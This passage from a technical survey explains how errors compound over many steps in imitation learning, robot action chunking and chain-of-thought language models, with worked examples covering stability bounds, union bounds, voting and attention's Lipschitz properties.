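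The restriction to simple policies completes the argument. A smooth policy is nearly linear near (0, 0), so the calculation above applies to it. Noise that does not depend on the state cannot help, because two runs that receive the same noise still move apart at the same rate. Doing nothing is stable in both systems, but a learner that does nothing no longer imitates the expert at a = 0. For a smooth policy, avoiding instability in this way adds an error of order 1/(ML²), which explains the cap.

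### When the system itself is unstable

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable without the expert, every learning algorithm has an execution error of at least a constant times min(2^K · ε_n, 1) on some smooth problem. This lower bound holds even if the policy is random, has jumps or depends on the entire history. In each of these problems, the expert still stabilises the system and a small training error is achievable. If ε_n is one millionth, 2^K · ε_n passes 1 after 20 steps.

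The theorem needs a state with enough dimensions, because K may be at most e^(d/8)/2. For K = 100, d must be at least 43. In one dimension, a learner can sometimes escape. Suppose the next state is either 2x + u or −2x + u, and the learner does not know which. A smooth policy that is 0 at 0 behaves like u = px near there, so it multiplies small errors by 2 + p or by −2 + p, and one of these is at least 2 in size. Each of the following policies gives up one property of simple policies:

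- Alternate between u = −2x and u = 2x. The wrong choice multiplies x by four in size, but the right one comes at the next step and brings it to 0. This policy depends on time as well as on the state.
- Divide the distances from 0 into bands, each reaching sixteen times as far as the last, and use −2x and 2x in alternate bands. After at most two wrong choices, x reaches a band where the choice is right. This policy is deterministic but jumps infinitely often near 0.
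- Toss a coin at each step to choose between −2x and 2x. The state becomes either 0 or four times as large. After t steps it is nonzero with probability 2^(−t), but then it is 4^t times its original size.

If harm cannot exceed 1 and the initial error is one millionth, the expected harm from the coin-toss policy peaks at about one thousandth. This is a thousand times the initial error, but far better than exponential growth up to the cap. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound for a broader class of random policies with smooth averages. Under a measure that gives more weight to rare large errors, the error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly than the training error as data accumulate.

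Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, use randomness differently. They require the policy's action probabilities to change only slightly, in total variation distance, when the state changes slightly. For example, if a state is 0.01 away from the expert's path and the Lipschitz constant is 2, the policy takes the same action as on the path with probability at least 98 percent. The deviation then seldom affects later actions. If the effects of changing the expert's actions also fade exponentially without corrective feedback, the execution error is at most a constant times K times the training error.

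Gaussian noise of fixed size meets this condition without contradicting the lower bound for simple policies. When the expert is deterministic, the noise itself counts towards the training error. Reducing the noise lowers this error but makes the action probabilities change faster with the state, which increases the constant in the bound. The bound therefore gives no useful limit in the hard problems.

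### Executing several actions before looking again

Many robot policies predict a chunk of actions and carry out all or part of it before they observe the state again. The robot cannot correct a mistake in the meantime, but it also reacts to the state less often, and in the example with two systems, the harm came from reacting wrongly at every step.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable without a controller. The learner plans each chunk with a model of the system. The model may be wrong, but the policy has to be stable together with it. The squared error during execution is then at most a constant times the squared training error, and the constant does not depend on K.

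The actions within a chunk are fixed, so the system's own stability shrinks any later deviation. The policy reacts only at the start of the next chunk. If that reaction and the temporary growth after it can multiply a deviation by 20, and the system shrinks the deviation by a tenth per step, a chunk of 29 actions is long enough to cancel the increase. A factor of 400 requires 57 actions, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the factor.

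The two systems above illustrate this. Suppose the true system is system 1, but the learner uses the expert and the model of system 2. If it observed the state after every action, it would multiply a by 2.3 each time. If it instead plans 20 actions at once, starting from b = 0, its model predicts that the first action brings a to 0, so it plans to do nothing for the other 19 steps. In fact, a grows to about 3.1 times its original size after four steps, but because system 1 is stable on its own, a falls to 38 percent of its original size after 20 steps. If the systems are swapped, it falls to 35 percent. In both cases the error shrinks from chunk to chunk, and the learner doesn't need to find out which system it is controlling. In the first case, chunks of 14 actions or fewer would be too short for the error to shrink.

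Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on the stable system from their main theorem. As they trained a policy for longer with plain behaviour cloning, its error on held-out recordings fell but its execution error rose. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. But random actions that ignored the state beat every learned policy. Their errors were larger at first but did not accumulate, because the system is stable when the actions don't depend on its state.

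Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues trained policies on 100 recordings of a deterministic expert with full state information in Tool Hang, a simulated robot-arm task that involves precise insertion. Executing more actions per chunk raised the success rate considerably, while predicting more actions without executing them had much less effect. Low-level controllers on such arms track the commanded position and stabilize the system. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking ruined performance there.

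### Does stability explain why chunking works?

Chunking can also help for reasons unrelated to error growth. Human demonstrators often pause, for example when the gripper reaches a drawer handle. Because the state hardly changes during the pause, a policy that uses only the current observation has no way to track how long the pause has lasted, but a single chunk can include all of it.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an older observation. They also tried drawing the age of the observation at random at each step. The success rates in percent were:

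| Simulated tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay did better than chunks, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main benefit there. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only about half of the gain from chunks, while a random delay recovered nearly all of it. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many earlier observations and so works like several models combined.

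Their theory also gives delay and chunking the same guarantee. Suppose the system and the policy have Lipschitz constants of 1, and deviations are not assumed to fade. A policy that reacts at every step can double a deviation each time, because the old deviation remains and the action adds another of the same size. Over a chunk of h actions, a deviation grows by a factor of at most h + 1, since every action in the chunk depends on the same earlier state. Over K steps, the bound is (h + 1)^(K/h) instead of 2^K. For K = 100, this is about 26 billion with h = 10 and 2,601 with h = 50, compared with about 10³⁰ when the policy reacts at every step. A delay of h steps gives a bound of the same order. Imitation works better from observations made before most of the deviation arose, provided that they predict the expert's later actions.

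Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, varied the expert instead, training the same kind of policy on recordings of automated experts that either used only the current state or also relied on memory. When the expert used only the current state, the policy usually did best if it observed again after every action. On a furniture assembly task, they also added expert corrections to the training data to reduce accumulated errors, but this changed the best number of actions per chunk much less than changing the expert did. When they gave policies a long enough history of observations, executing several actions between observations no longer helped.

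This conflicts with the Tool Hang result of Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, whose expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small number of recordings may have inflated the accumulated errors there. Another possible reason is that the expert succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, so keeping only its successful runs could make its recorded behaviour depend on the past. The guarantee for chunking still holds under its assumptions, but a higher success rate with chunks is not by itself evidence that a policy had suffered from exponential error growth.

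In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested the assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Starting from many states, Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and fitted an exponential rate to the resulting deviation. Goyal classified a state as contracting if the fitted rate would at least halve the deviation over the measured period, and as expanding if it would at least double it. Both labels also required the direction of change to be statistically clear.

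Over 24 steps, 0 to 5.5 percent of states were contracting and 3 to 31 percent were expanding, depending on the task and the source of the states. Over 8 steps, 40 to 85 percent were expanding, because deviations grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Contracting states were also rare when the policy instead chose a new action at every step.

Incremental stability allows the deviation to grow at first, since C can exceed 1, but it must shrink later. If the deviation takes more than 24 steps to halve, cancelling a twentyfold stretch requires chunks of more than 100 actions. Some of the policies Goyal tested produced only eight actions at a time. The measurements therefore don't support applying the guarantee to these policies, although chunking may still help them for other reasons.

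### Demonstrations that include small mistakes

The recordings in the two-system example don't reveal how the expert reacts to a, because a is always 0. If a varied a little, they would show whether the right term was −1.4a or 0.9a. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning works if the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction. More precisely, after the first step the states must have a probability density whose logarithm changes at a limited rate on a convex region, and only a few states can be near or beyond the region's edge. The policies must be smooth and the expert must stabilise the system, but the system may be unstable without control. For fixed dimension and stability constants, the execution error is at most proportional to K times the training error, plus a term for the states near or beyond the edge.

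Expert recordings rarely vary this much, because a good expert corrects deviations quickly. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues propose adding random noise to the expert's actions during execution. The recordings keep the expert's intended actions, so they show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. If half of the recordings contain such noise, the squared execution error is at most of order K/σ² times the squared training error, where σ is the size of the noise. This holds even if the system is unstable without the expert. The lower bound for unstable systems does not apply here, because it assumes recordings of the undisturbed expert.

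The noise and the learner's mistakes both enter the system through the actions, so they push the state mainly in the same directions. The noise therefore does not have to move the state in every direction, and the directions in which the system amplifies errors most also receive the most training data.

The recipe needs some recordings without noise, because in a nonlinear system the disturbed paths can drift away from the undisturbed one. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues show that training on disturbed recordings alone can leave an error of order σ⁴, however well the policy fits them. The recordings must also contain the intended action rather than the disturbed one. On HalfCheetah, with disturbances of about 0.4 on actions between −1 and 1, training on the disturbed actions failed badly, while training on the intended ones improved performance.

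With enough noise, the method matched DAgger on HalfCheetah. DAgger runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reaches, and trains again on the enlarged data. Adding noise to the expert's actions needs only one round of recording and never requires running a half-trained policy. However, the expert must be able to work safely despite the noise, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues warn that adding it may be undesirable for very dexterous tasks.

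More recent methods try to spare the expert this work. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds noise to states after they are recorded and generates a path from them back to the expert's. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trains a model on the recordings to generate new observations with matching actions. These corrections can be wrong because they are computed rather than provided by the expert.

A policy that is more accurate on the expert's path still needs such corrections. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) trains policies to match the expert's actions and their derivatives, which tightens the bound on the error along the path. But the bound on the deviation at time t still multiplies that error by a factor proportional to (e^(βt) − 1)/β. With β = 0.1, this expression is about 17 at t = 10 and 1,474 at t = 50.

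Training on the states that the learner itself reaches can change how fast errors grow. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) studies the control of a plasma, a gas of charged particles, from partial observations. In this setting, behaviour cloning can amplify errors exponentially. If the policy has a small imitation error in the states it reaches itself, the electric field grows at most polynomially for a period that lengthens as this error falls.

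## Guarantees from exact agreement instead of stability

Procedures with discrete steps can have guarantees without a Lipschitz condition, because a step that picks from a finite list, as a language model does when it chooses its next token, can be exactly right. If every step is exactly right, the procedure stays on the correct trajectory, and it doesn't matter how strongly later steps would have amplified an error. When actions are real numbers, a learned policy almost never matches the expert exactly, so later steps nearly always have some deviation to amplify.

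### Counting first mistakes

Suppose that at each step of the correct trajectory, the learned map f differs from the correct map g with probability at most e over the prompts. Both trajectories start with the same question. If f answers it correctly, the second questions are also the same, and so on. The trajectories can separate only at a step where f gives a wrong answer to a question from the correct trajectory. The probability that this happens at least once in K steps is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities, so

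P(the two trajectories differ) ≤ Ke.

This is the union bound. For e = 0.001 and K = 200, it gives 0.20. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the exact probability is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.18. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) assumes independence and bounds the probability of a flawless run above by exp(−Ke). The union bound holds without independence. If each step fails on a different 0.1 percent of prompts, 20 percent of runs go wrong, but if all steps fail on the same 0.1 percent, only 0.1 percent of runs do.

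This argument does not depend on how sensitive the step rule is to its input. Before the first mistake, f and g receive identical inputs, so there is no difference to amplify. After it, the bound counts the whole run as a failure, however far the trajectories drift apart. The bound is therefore the same even if the step rule contains an if-statement.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues. In their constructions, f's first answer is always wrong, so e is 1 and the union bound gives no guarantee.

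A test can estimate e, unlike the uniform error. The test questions can be taken from the correct trajectory in worked solutions, and 100 mistakes on 100,000 such questions suggest an e of about 0.001 for prompts of the same kind. The bound can overstate how often final answers are wrong, because a model may write 15 for 7 × 2, correct the mistake and still arrive at 182.

If the steps have different error probabilities, the bound is their sum, which lies between the largest and K times the largest. For a fixed number of steps, the hardest step therefore determines how much data the chain needs, up to a constant factor. Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, prove a similar result under the squared loss, for models that learn each step from examples in the prompt. One of their tasks is sparse parity, which means deciding whether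 a few relevant bits of a string contain an odd number of ones. Their learner cannot learn this in a single step, however much data it has, but it can with suitable intermediate steps. They fix K and limit the size of the learned weights, so their result does not describe how errors grow as chains get longer.

### The union bound as a stability bound

We can also derive the union bound from the stability theory using a different distance. Let the distance between two strings be 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. Every map with one input then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because any two different inputs are 1 apart and any two outputs are at most 1 apart.

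However, the uniform error is 1 if f and g differ on even one input. The simple recursion with L = 1 then bounds the final distance by K, although no distance can exceed 1. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues also covers this case, since it allows the 0-1 loss and any space of questions and answers, but its bound is no more informative. In the multiplication of 7 by 26, each question depends on at most two earlier answers, so the step rule has constant 2. One wrong answer anywhere makes the bound 2 · (1 + 2 + 4) = 14.

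Averages solve the problem. Let E_k be 0 if the procedure's state after k steps is the correct one and 1 otherwise. If s is the correct state before step k, the recursion gives

E_k ≤ E_{k−1} + (distance between f(s) and g(s)).

The average of the last term over prompts is the probability of a mistake at that step, which is at most e. After K steps, the average of E_K is at most Ke.

The union bound is therefore the simple recursion with L = 1 and the average error on the correct trajectory in place of the uniform error. The same averaging works for ordinary distances, but then L has to be known and may exceed 1. With the 0-or-1 distance, errors add up but never multiply, but f has to be exactly right on nearly all questions because even a close answer has distance 1 if it is wrong.

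### When every later step has a cost

The union bound limits the probability of a failed run. If each step can also incur a loss, the bound on the expected total loss grows with the square of the run's length. Suppose the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and is 1 at every step once a run has left the correct trajectory. A first mistake at step k causes a loss of at most K − k + 1, so the expected total loss is at most e · K(K + 1)/2, or about 20 for e = 0.001 and K = 200.

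Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of order K²e for imitation learning in 2010. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), this order can be necessary even in a system with three states. For example, a car that leaves the road with probability 0.001 at each step and never returns spends an average of about 19 of 200 steps off the road, and about 71 of 400. Growth with the square of K is still much slower than the exponential growth that can occur in continuous control.

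The cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps K if the expert could always recover from a mistake at little added cost. Let μ be the largest cost that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the policy errs with probability at most e in the states it reaches itself, its expected cost is at most μKe, which is 0.6 when μ = 3 and Ke = 0.2. This is why DAgger trains on those states.

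### Judging whole runs

A learner can avoid even the factor K in the union bound if it compares candidates on whole runs. Suppose it has N deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and chooses one that matches all n recorded runs at every step. A candidate that goes wrong somewhere in more than a share q of runs passes this test with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−qn). The probability that any such candidate passes is therefore at most N · exp(−qn). Setting this equal to δ gives

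q = log(N/δ)/n.

With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, q is about 0.0017. So with 95 percent confidence, the chosen policy makes a mistake in at most 0.17 percent of runs, regardless of the number of steps.

Foster and colleagues extend this idea to candidate policies that act at random, using the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to the recorded action. Language models are normally trained with this loss. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the losses over a run add up to minus the logarithm of the run's probability. Minimising the total loss over the recorded runs therefore selects the policy under which they are most probable.

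Their proof measures how far apart two distributions P and Q over whole runs are by the squared Hellinger distance,

h²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that share no runs. If the expert's policy is among the N candidates, the learned policy is within 2 log(N/δ)/n of it, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a deterministic expert, the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run is at most four times this distance. It makes no difference whether we measure this probability on the expert's runs or on the policy's own, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement.

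If the total cost of a run lies between 0 and R, the resulting bound on the extra cost is 8R · log(2N/δ)/n. With the numbers above it is 0.014R, whether a run has 200 steps or 200,000.

The result depends on the same policy being used at every step. If each of 200 steps had its own 1,000 candidates, there would be 1,000²⁰⁰ combinations, and log N would rise from 6.9 to about 1,382. The expert also needs to be deterministic. With a random expert, the error falls in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. If each step can add a penalty of up to 1, keeping the total extra penalty below a fixed level can then require a number of recordings that grows with K² instead of K.

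Asking the expert for corrections does not improve the worst case here. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner does worse than the expert by an amount of order K/n, even if it can query the expert during training. In continuous control, by contrast, recordings alone can leave the learner unable to tell how to react to a deviation. DAgger can still help in discrete problems when each step has its own policy.

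Foster and colleagues also tested how performance depends on run length by training policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game on runs of different lengths. They scaled the total reward so that it did not depend on length. As runs got longer, the gap to the expert did not grow for the robot and shrank slightly for the game. The robot's actions are continuous, so errors could in principle have grown exponentially, but they did not in this task.

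### How many worked solutions a learner needs

Joshi and colleagues ask the same question for their token generators, comparing a learner that sees whole chains with one that sees only prompts and final answers. With N possible generators, about log N examples are enough for either learner, because N generators can produce at most N different maps from prompts to answers.

Classes with infinitely many generators behave differently. The table gives the results for binary tokens, leaving out constants and the dependence on accuracy.

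| Class of generators | Final answers only | Whole chains |
|---|---|---|
| N generators | log N | log N |
| VC dimension D | K · D | D · log K |
| Littlestone dimension M | M · log K | at most M · log K |

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make when it predicts labels one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction. It is at least the VC dimension and can be infinite even when the VC dimension is 1, as with threshold rules on a line.

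A learner that sees only final answers cannot avoid the factor K in the second row. For every D and K, Joshi and colleagues construct a class on which any such learner with fewer than DK/2 examples has a risk of at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.8. For D = 10 and K = 200, this threshold is 1,000 examples.

Whole chains are more informative because each prefix of a chain, paired with its next token, is an example for the same generator, so n chains of K steps give the learner nK examples. A class of VC dimension D can label nK inputs in at most (2.72nK/D)^D ways. The amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of that number, D · log(2.72nK/D). For D = 10, doubling the length of the chains increases this logarithm by only about 7.

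Sharing one generator across steps is again essential. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) traces the model back to Malach's 2023 work, in which each step could have a different generator. When the generators can differ, the data needed grows in proportion to K, even if the learner sees whole chains.

Later papers study whether the remaining log K factor is necessary. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers learners that must reproduce the whole chain, so one wrong token makes the answer wrong. It describes an earlier result that removes the explicit dependence on K but introduces a larger factor for the complexity of the class. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* obtains an optimal learner by bagging, which combines predictors trained on different resamples of the data.

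For a larger vocabulary, Joshi and colleagues' bounds are multiplied by the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. If tokens can be any real number, the class of final answers can be infinitely complex even when the class of generators is simple.

### Why this does not work for continuous outputs

For real-valued outputs, a learner cannot guarantee exact agreement even in one step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* considers functions on the unit interval with Lipschitz constant 1. From n noiseless examples, a learner can reach an error of order 1/n, but on the worst such function its expected 0-1 loss is still 1.

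The proof uses a function that is a sum of more than n cosine waves with random weights. Each example gives one equation for the weights, so n examples leave at least one combination of them undetermined. At almost every new input, the correct value then has a continuous distribution, so any single guess is right with probability 0. The learner can narrow the value down to a tiny interval but cannot determine it exactly. The same argument works for much smoother functions. With e = 1, the union bound is K, and the guarantee of Foster and colleagues also fails, because its measure of distance also counts a close guess as no better than a distant one.

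A distance that does reward them brings the Lipschitz conditions back. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) points out that for deterministic outputs, the Wasserstein distance is just the ordinary distance between them. But if future rewards count γ times as much with each step, a standard way to limit how much a small error costs requires

γ · L_S · (1 + L_f) < 1,

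where L_S and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the system and the policy. For γ = 0.95 and L_f = 1, L_S must be below about 0.53, so the system has to shrink differences by nearly half at each step.

Rounding the outputs makes exact agreement possible again, but only if f is very accurate. Suppose we round to two decimal places and f is within 0.0005 of g. If the values are evenly spread, a rounding boundary lies between the two answers in up to 5 percent of cases, so Ke can be as high as 10 for 200 steps. Lowering that limit to 0.2 would require f to be within 0.00001 of g.

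Rounding also changes the task if the expert does not round. Each rounded action can be off by 0.005, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that such errors can grow exponentially. At the 15 percent growth per step in the earlier two-system example, an error of 0.005 becomes about 5.4 after 50 steps. This problem does not arise for text because its correct steps are already discrete.

### When no candidate is right

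The guarantees for whole runs assume that one of the candidates is the correct process. This assumption fails for language models, a case called misspecification, because they learn from text that people wrote and no model of limited size exactly reproduces the process by which people write.

A learner can then at best do nearly as well as the best available candidate. Let OPT be that candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the truth. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) seek a learner whose squared distance is at most C · OPT, plus a term that vanishes as the amount of data grows. They want C to stay small as K grows.

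With unlimited computing time, the ρ-estimator achieves a constant C for any K by comparing candidates in pairs on whole runs, but the search is impractical for large classes. With ordinary next-token training on the logarithmic loss, C can grow in proportion to K, no matter how much data is available. C can even be infinite if a candidate gives probability 0 to something that does occur, because a single such event makes the loss infinite and rules out the candidate even if it is otherwise almost perfect.

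Rohatgi and colleagues fix the second problem for a learner that imitates another model whose probabilities it can see. During training, the learner mixes a little of that model's probability into each candidate's, which keeps the loss finite. The factor K remains, and they prove that no method that fits the model one position at a time can avoid it in general. But their proof uses a construction in which OPT is 2^(−K), so for K = 50 the amplified error is still far below one trillionth. The linear growth under ordinary training matters more in practice, because it also occurs when OPT is much larger.

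### A rare context that spoils the common one

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give a simple example of linear growth. A model writes K binary tokens and has one adjustable number θ between 0 and 1. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the two kinds of context are:

| | Common context | Rare context |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − 1/K | 1/K |
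| Correct tokens | fair coin tosses | all ones |
| Model's probability of a one | σ(θ/√K) | σ(θ) |

At θ = 0, the model tosses a fair coin everywhere. It is perfect in the common context and almost always wrong in the rare one, so its squared Hellinger distance from the truth is about 2/K.

Training leads to θ = 1. The rare context occurs with probability 1/K, but each time it contributes the loss of K tokens, so its average contribution does not shrink as K grows. This contribution falls from 0.69 at θ = 0 to 0.31 at θ = 1, while the loss in the common context rises by about 0.125. The trained model is therefore slightly wrong in nearly every run. This has almost no benefit in the rare context, where the model writes a one with probability 0.73, so for K = 100 the chance of 100 ones in a row is still negligible.

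| K | Distance at θ = 0 | Distance after training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.081 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.062 | 309 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.062 | about 30,800 |

For K = 10,000, the trained model writes about 5,025 ones in a common context instead of 5,000, while chance alone typically moves the count by 50. The model's probabilities are off by 0.0025 per token. The union bound cannot capture such a small effect because it adds these errors up to 25, while the total variation distance between whole runs is only about 0.2.

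More data would not change θ. The tokens do not depend on one another, so the model never continues from its own mistakes. Stability conditions cannot prevent this kind of error growth because it does not come from feeding outputs back in. In this example, adding a second parameter so that each context has its own would remove most of the error growth.

Jiang and colleagues show that an efficient learner can reduce the factor from K to about √K, or to the number of adjustable parameters if that is smaller. For K = 10,000, the factor drops from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants. With one parameter, as in the example, the factor is a constant, and the learner's error is of order 1/K.

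When there are many parameters, the method gives less weight to a few exceptional runs so that they cannot dominate training. Let α measure how much of the truth the best candidate badly underestimates, and let τ be the share of ordinary, unweighted training that the method keeps. The error has one part of order α/τ and another of order τKα. Raising τ shrinks the first part but enlarges the second, and the two balance at τ = 1/√K, where each is of order √K · α.

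They also prove that no efficient learner that has to return a single model from the class can do substantially better for every number of parameters. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Both results concern binary tokens and models that weight a fixed list of features, whereas a working language model also learns its features. It is still not known whether an efficient learner could beat √K by returning something outside the class.

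### Correcting errors between steps

Ke reaches 1 for a long enough chain, however small e is. If mistakes are independent, half of all runs are flawless at a length of log(1/2)/log(1 − e) steps, which is 693 for e = 0.001 and 6,931 for e = 0.0001. Sinha and colleagues conclude that seemingly negligible gains in single-step accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

This formula assumes constant accuracy, but some of the tested models became less accurate as mistakes built up in their history. That decline doesn't affect the union bound, which counts only first mistakes, but it affects how much of the remaining task a model can do. The measurements date from September 2025, so current models can probably keep going longer.

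A procedure can also remove mistakes before they enter the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each one until some answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples agree with one another, which is the worst case. The wrong answer then wins with probability

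1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

For p = 0.9 and k = 8, the error probability per step is about 2.3 in 100 million. By the union bound, the probability of any error over a million steps is at most about 0.023, and each step takes about ten samples on average. A billion steps would need a lead of 11 votes for a 90 percent chance of success. The required lead grows with the logarithm of K, so the total number of samples grows like K · log K. With this method, the system completed its million steps without an error. Voting also keeps mistakes out of the history, which should prevent the decline that Sinha and colleagues observed.

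The calculation requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If p is 0.4 and all other samples agree on the same wrong answer, the right answer is the first to lead by 8 votes less than 4 percent of the time. Samples from one model can share a preference for a wrong answer. If that happens on one step in 1,000, more votes cannot push e much below 0.001, and the bound for 200 steps stays near 0.20. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or moves in a game, and two correct paragraphs rarely match word for word.

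An alternative is to check each answer before using it. If a check catches 90 percent of wrong answers and the model tries again after each rejection, e falls from 0.001 to about 0.0001, and the bound for 200 steps falls from 0.20 to 0.02. This assumes that a new attempt is as likely to be right as the first. If the model instead repeats the same mistake on every attempt, and the check misses it at random one time in ten, the check will accept the wrong answer after ten attempts on average.

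Repairing a finished solution is harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides repair into detecting that something is wrong, locating the first wrong step and correcting it. If a model managed each part 80 percent of the time, it would repair about half of its wrong solutions. Checking after every step removes the need to locate the first wrong one.

Having several models debate an answer has weaker theoretical support. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) proves guarantees for networks in which a result may be missing but is never wrong. It classes step-by-step voting as a related form of redundancy but excludes debate, because a message can be persuasive and confident but wrong.

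## How sensitive trained language models are

The guarantees based on exact agreement hold however strongly a model reacts to small changes in its input. The other guarantees depend on that reaction, which is awkward to measure in a language model because text has no small changes. The closest sentence to a given one still differs from it by a whole token. Researchers get around this in several ways:

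- They slightly change the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and measure how far later layers or the output probabilities move.
- They keep the text fixed, change only how the computer rounds its numbers, and look for the first token that differs.
- They reword the prompt and compare the final answers.

A model can look stable by one of these measures and unstable by another. Suppose the two most probable next tokens have probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 percent. A tiny change to the embeddings might shift each by only 0.2 percentage points and still reverse their order. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would then choose the other token. Every later token may differ as a result, although the final answer may still be the same.

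### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Language models are usually transformers, whose attention layers combine information across tokens. An attention layer computes vectors from the tokens and scores each pair of tokens by a dot product. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for each token is a weighted average over the tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs.

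Three tokens are enough to see why. Let each token be a single number, with values x, t and −t, and set all the layer's fixed weights to 1. The output for the first token is

y(x) = (x·e^(x²) + t·e^(xt) − t·e^(−xt)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xt) + e^(−xt)).

At x = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. With t = 100, raising x from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to about 57.5. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

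Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, split the response of attention into two parts. The first is the change in a token's output when the attention weights are held fixed. This is an average of the changes in the inputs, so, ignoring the layer's fixed matrices, it can't exceed the largest of them. The second part comes from the change in the attention weights. The scores are products of tokens, so a change in one token is multiplied by the size of the others. The new weights are then applied to the same tokens, so large tokens amplify the change a second time. Softmax doesn't add to this amplification, because its Lipschitz constant is 1/2.

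In practice, normalisation layers rescale the token vectors and so keep them from becoming arbitrarily large. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, quote a bound for n tokens of length at most r. For a single attention unit whose weight matrices contribute factors of 1, it is

√3 · √(r⁴(4n + 1) + n).

For 1,000 tokens, the bound is about 122 if r = 1 and about 11,000 if r = 10. The bound is pessimistic. Tomihari and Karakida measured untrained attention layers followed by normalisation and found that the spectral norm of the Jacobian did not grow with the number of tokens.

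Normalisation is also very sensitive near zero, because rescaling to length 1 sends 0.001 to 1 and −0.001 to −1. Tomihari and Karakida therefore assume that every vector has length at least R before normalisation, and their Lipschitz constant is proportional to 1/R. A trained transformer can thus have a finite Lipschitz constant on the inputs it actually receives, but a worst-case bound on that constant may be far too large to be useful.

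### Adding up the paths of an error

A step's measured Jacobian can replace its worst-case Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues bound the extra loss when a model runs on its own steps by a first-order term plus a remainder. The first-order term multiplies the error at each step by an amplification factor that describes how the error propagates.

Let a(i, t) be the largest spectral norm of the derivative of step t's output with respect to the earlier answer i. An error at step i can reach step t directly, or it can first reach some step k in between and pass from there to t. The amplification factor is therefore

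ρ(i, t) = a(i, t) + Σ ρ(i, k) · a(k, t), summed over the steps k between i and t.

Multiplying this out gives one product for every path from i to t. In the 7 × 26 calculation, the only path from the first answer to the last goes through the second, so the factor is 10 · 1 = 10. The error grew by exactly this factor.

A language model can read all its earlier steps, so there may be many more paths. If every step depends on every earlier one with the same norm a, the factors for errors reaching step K add up to

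(1 + a)^(K−1) − 1.

With a = 0.5 and K = 20, the total is about 2,216, even though each single dependence halves an error. To rule out exponential growth, the norms for all the inputs of a step must add up to no more than 1, which is why the constants of separate inputs are added.

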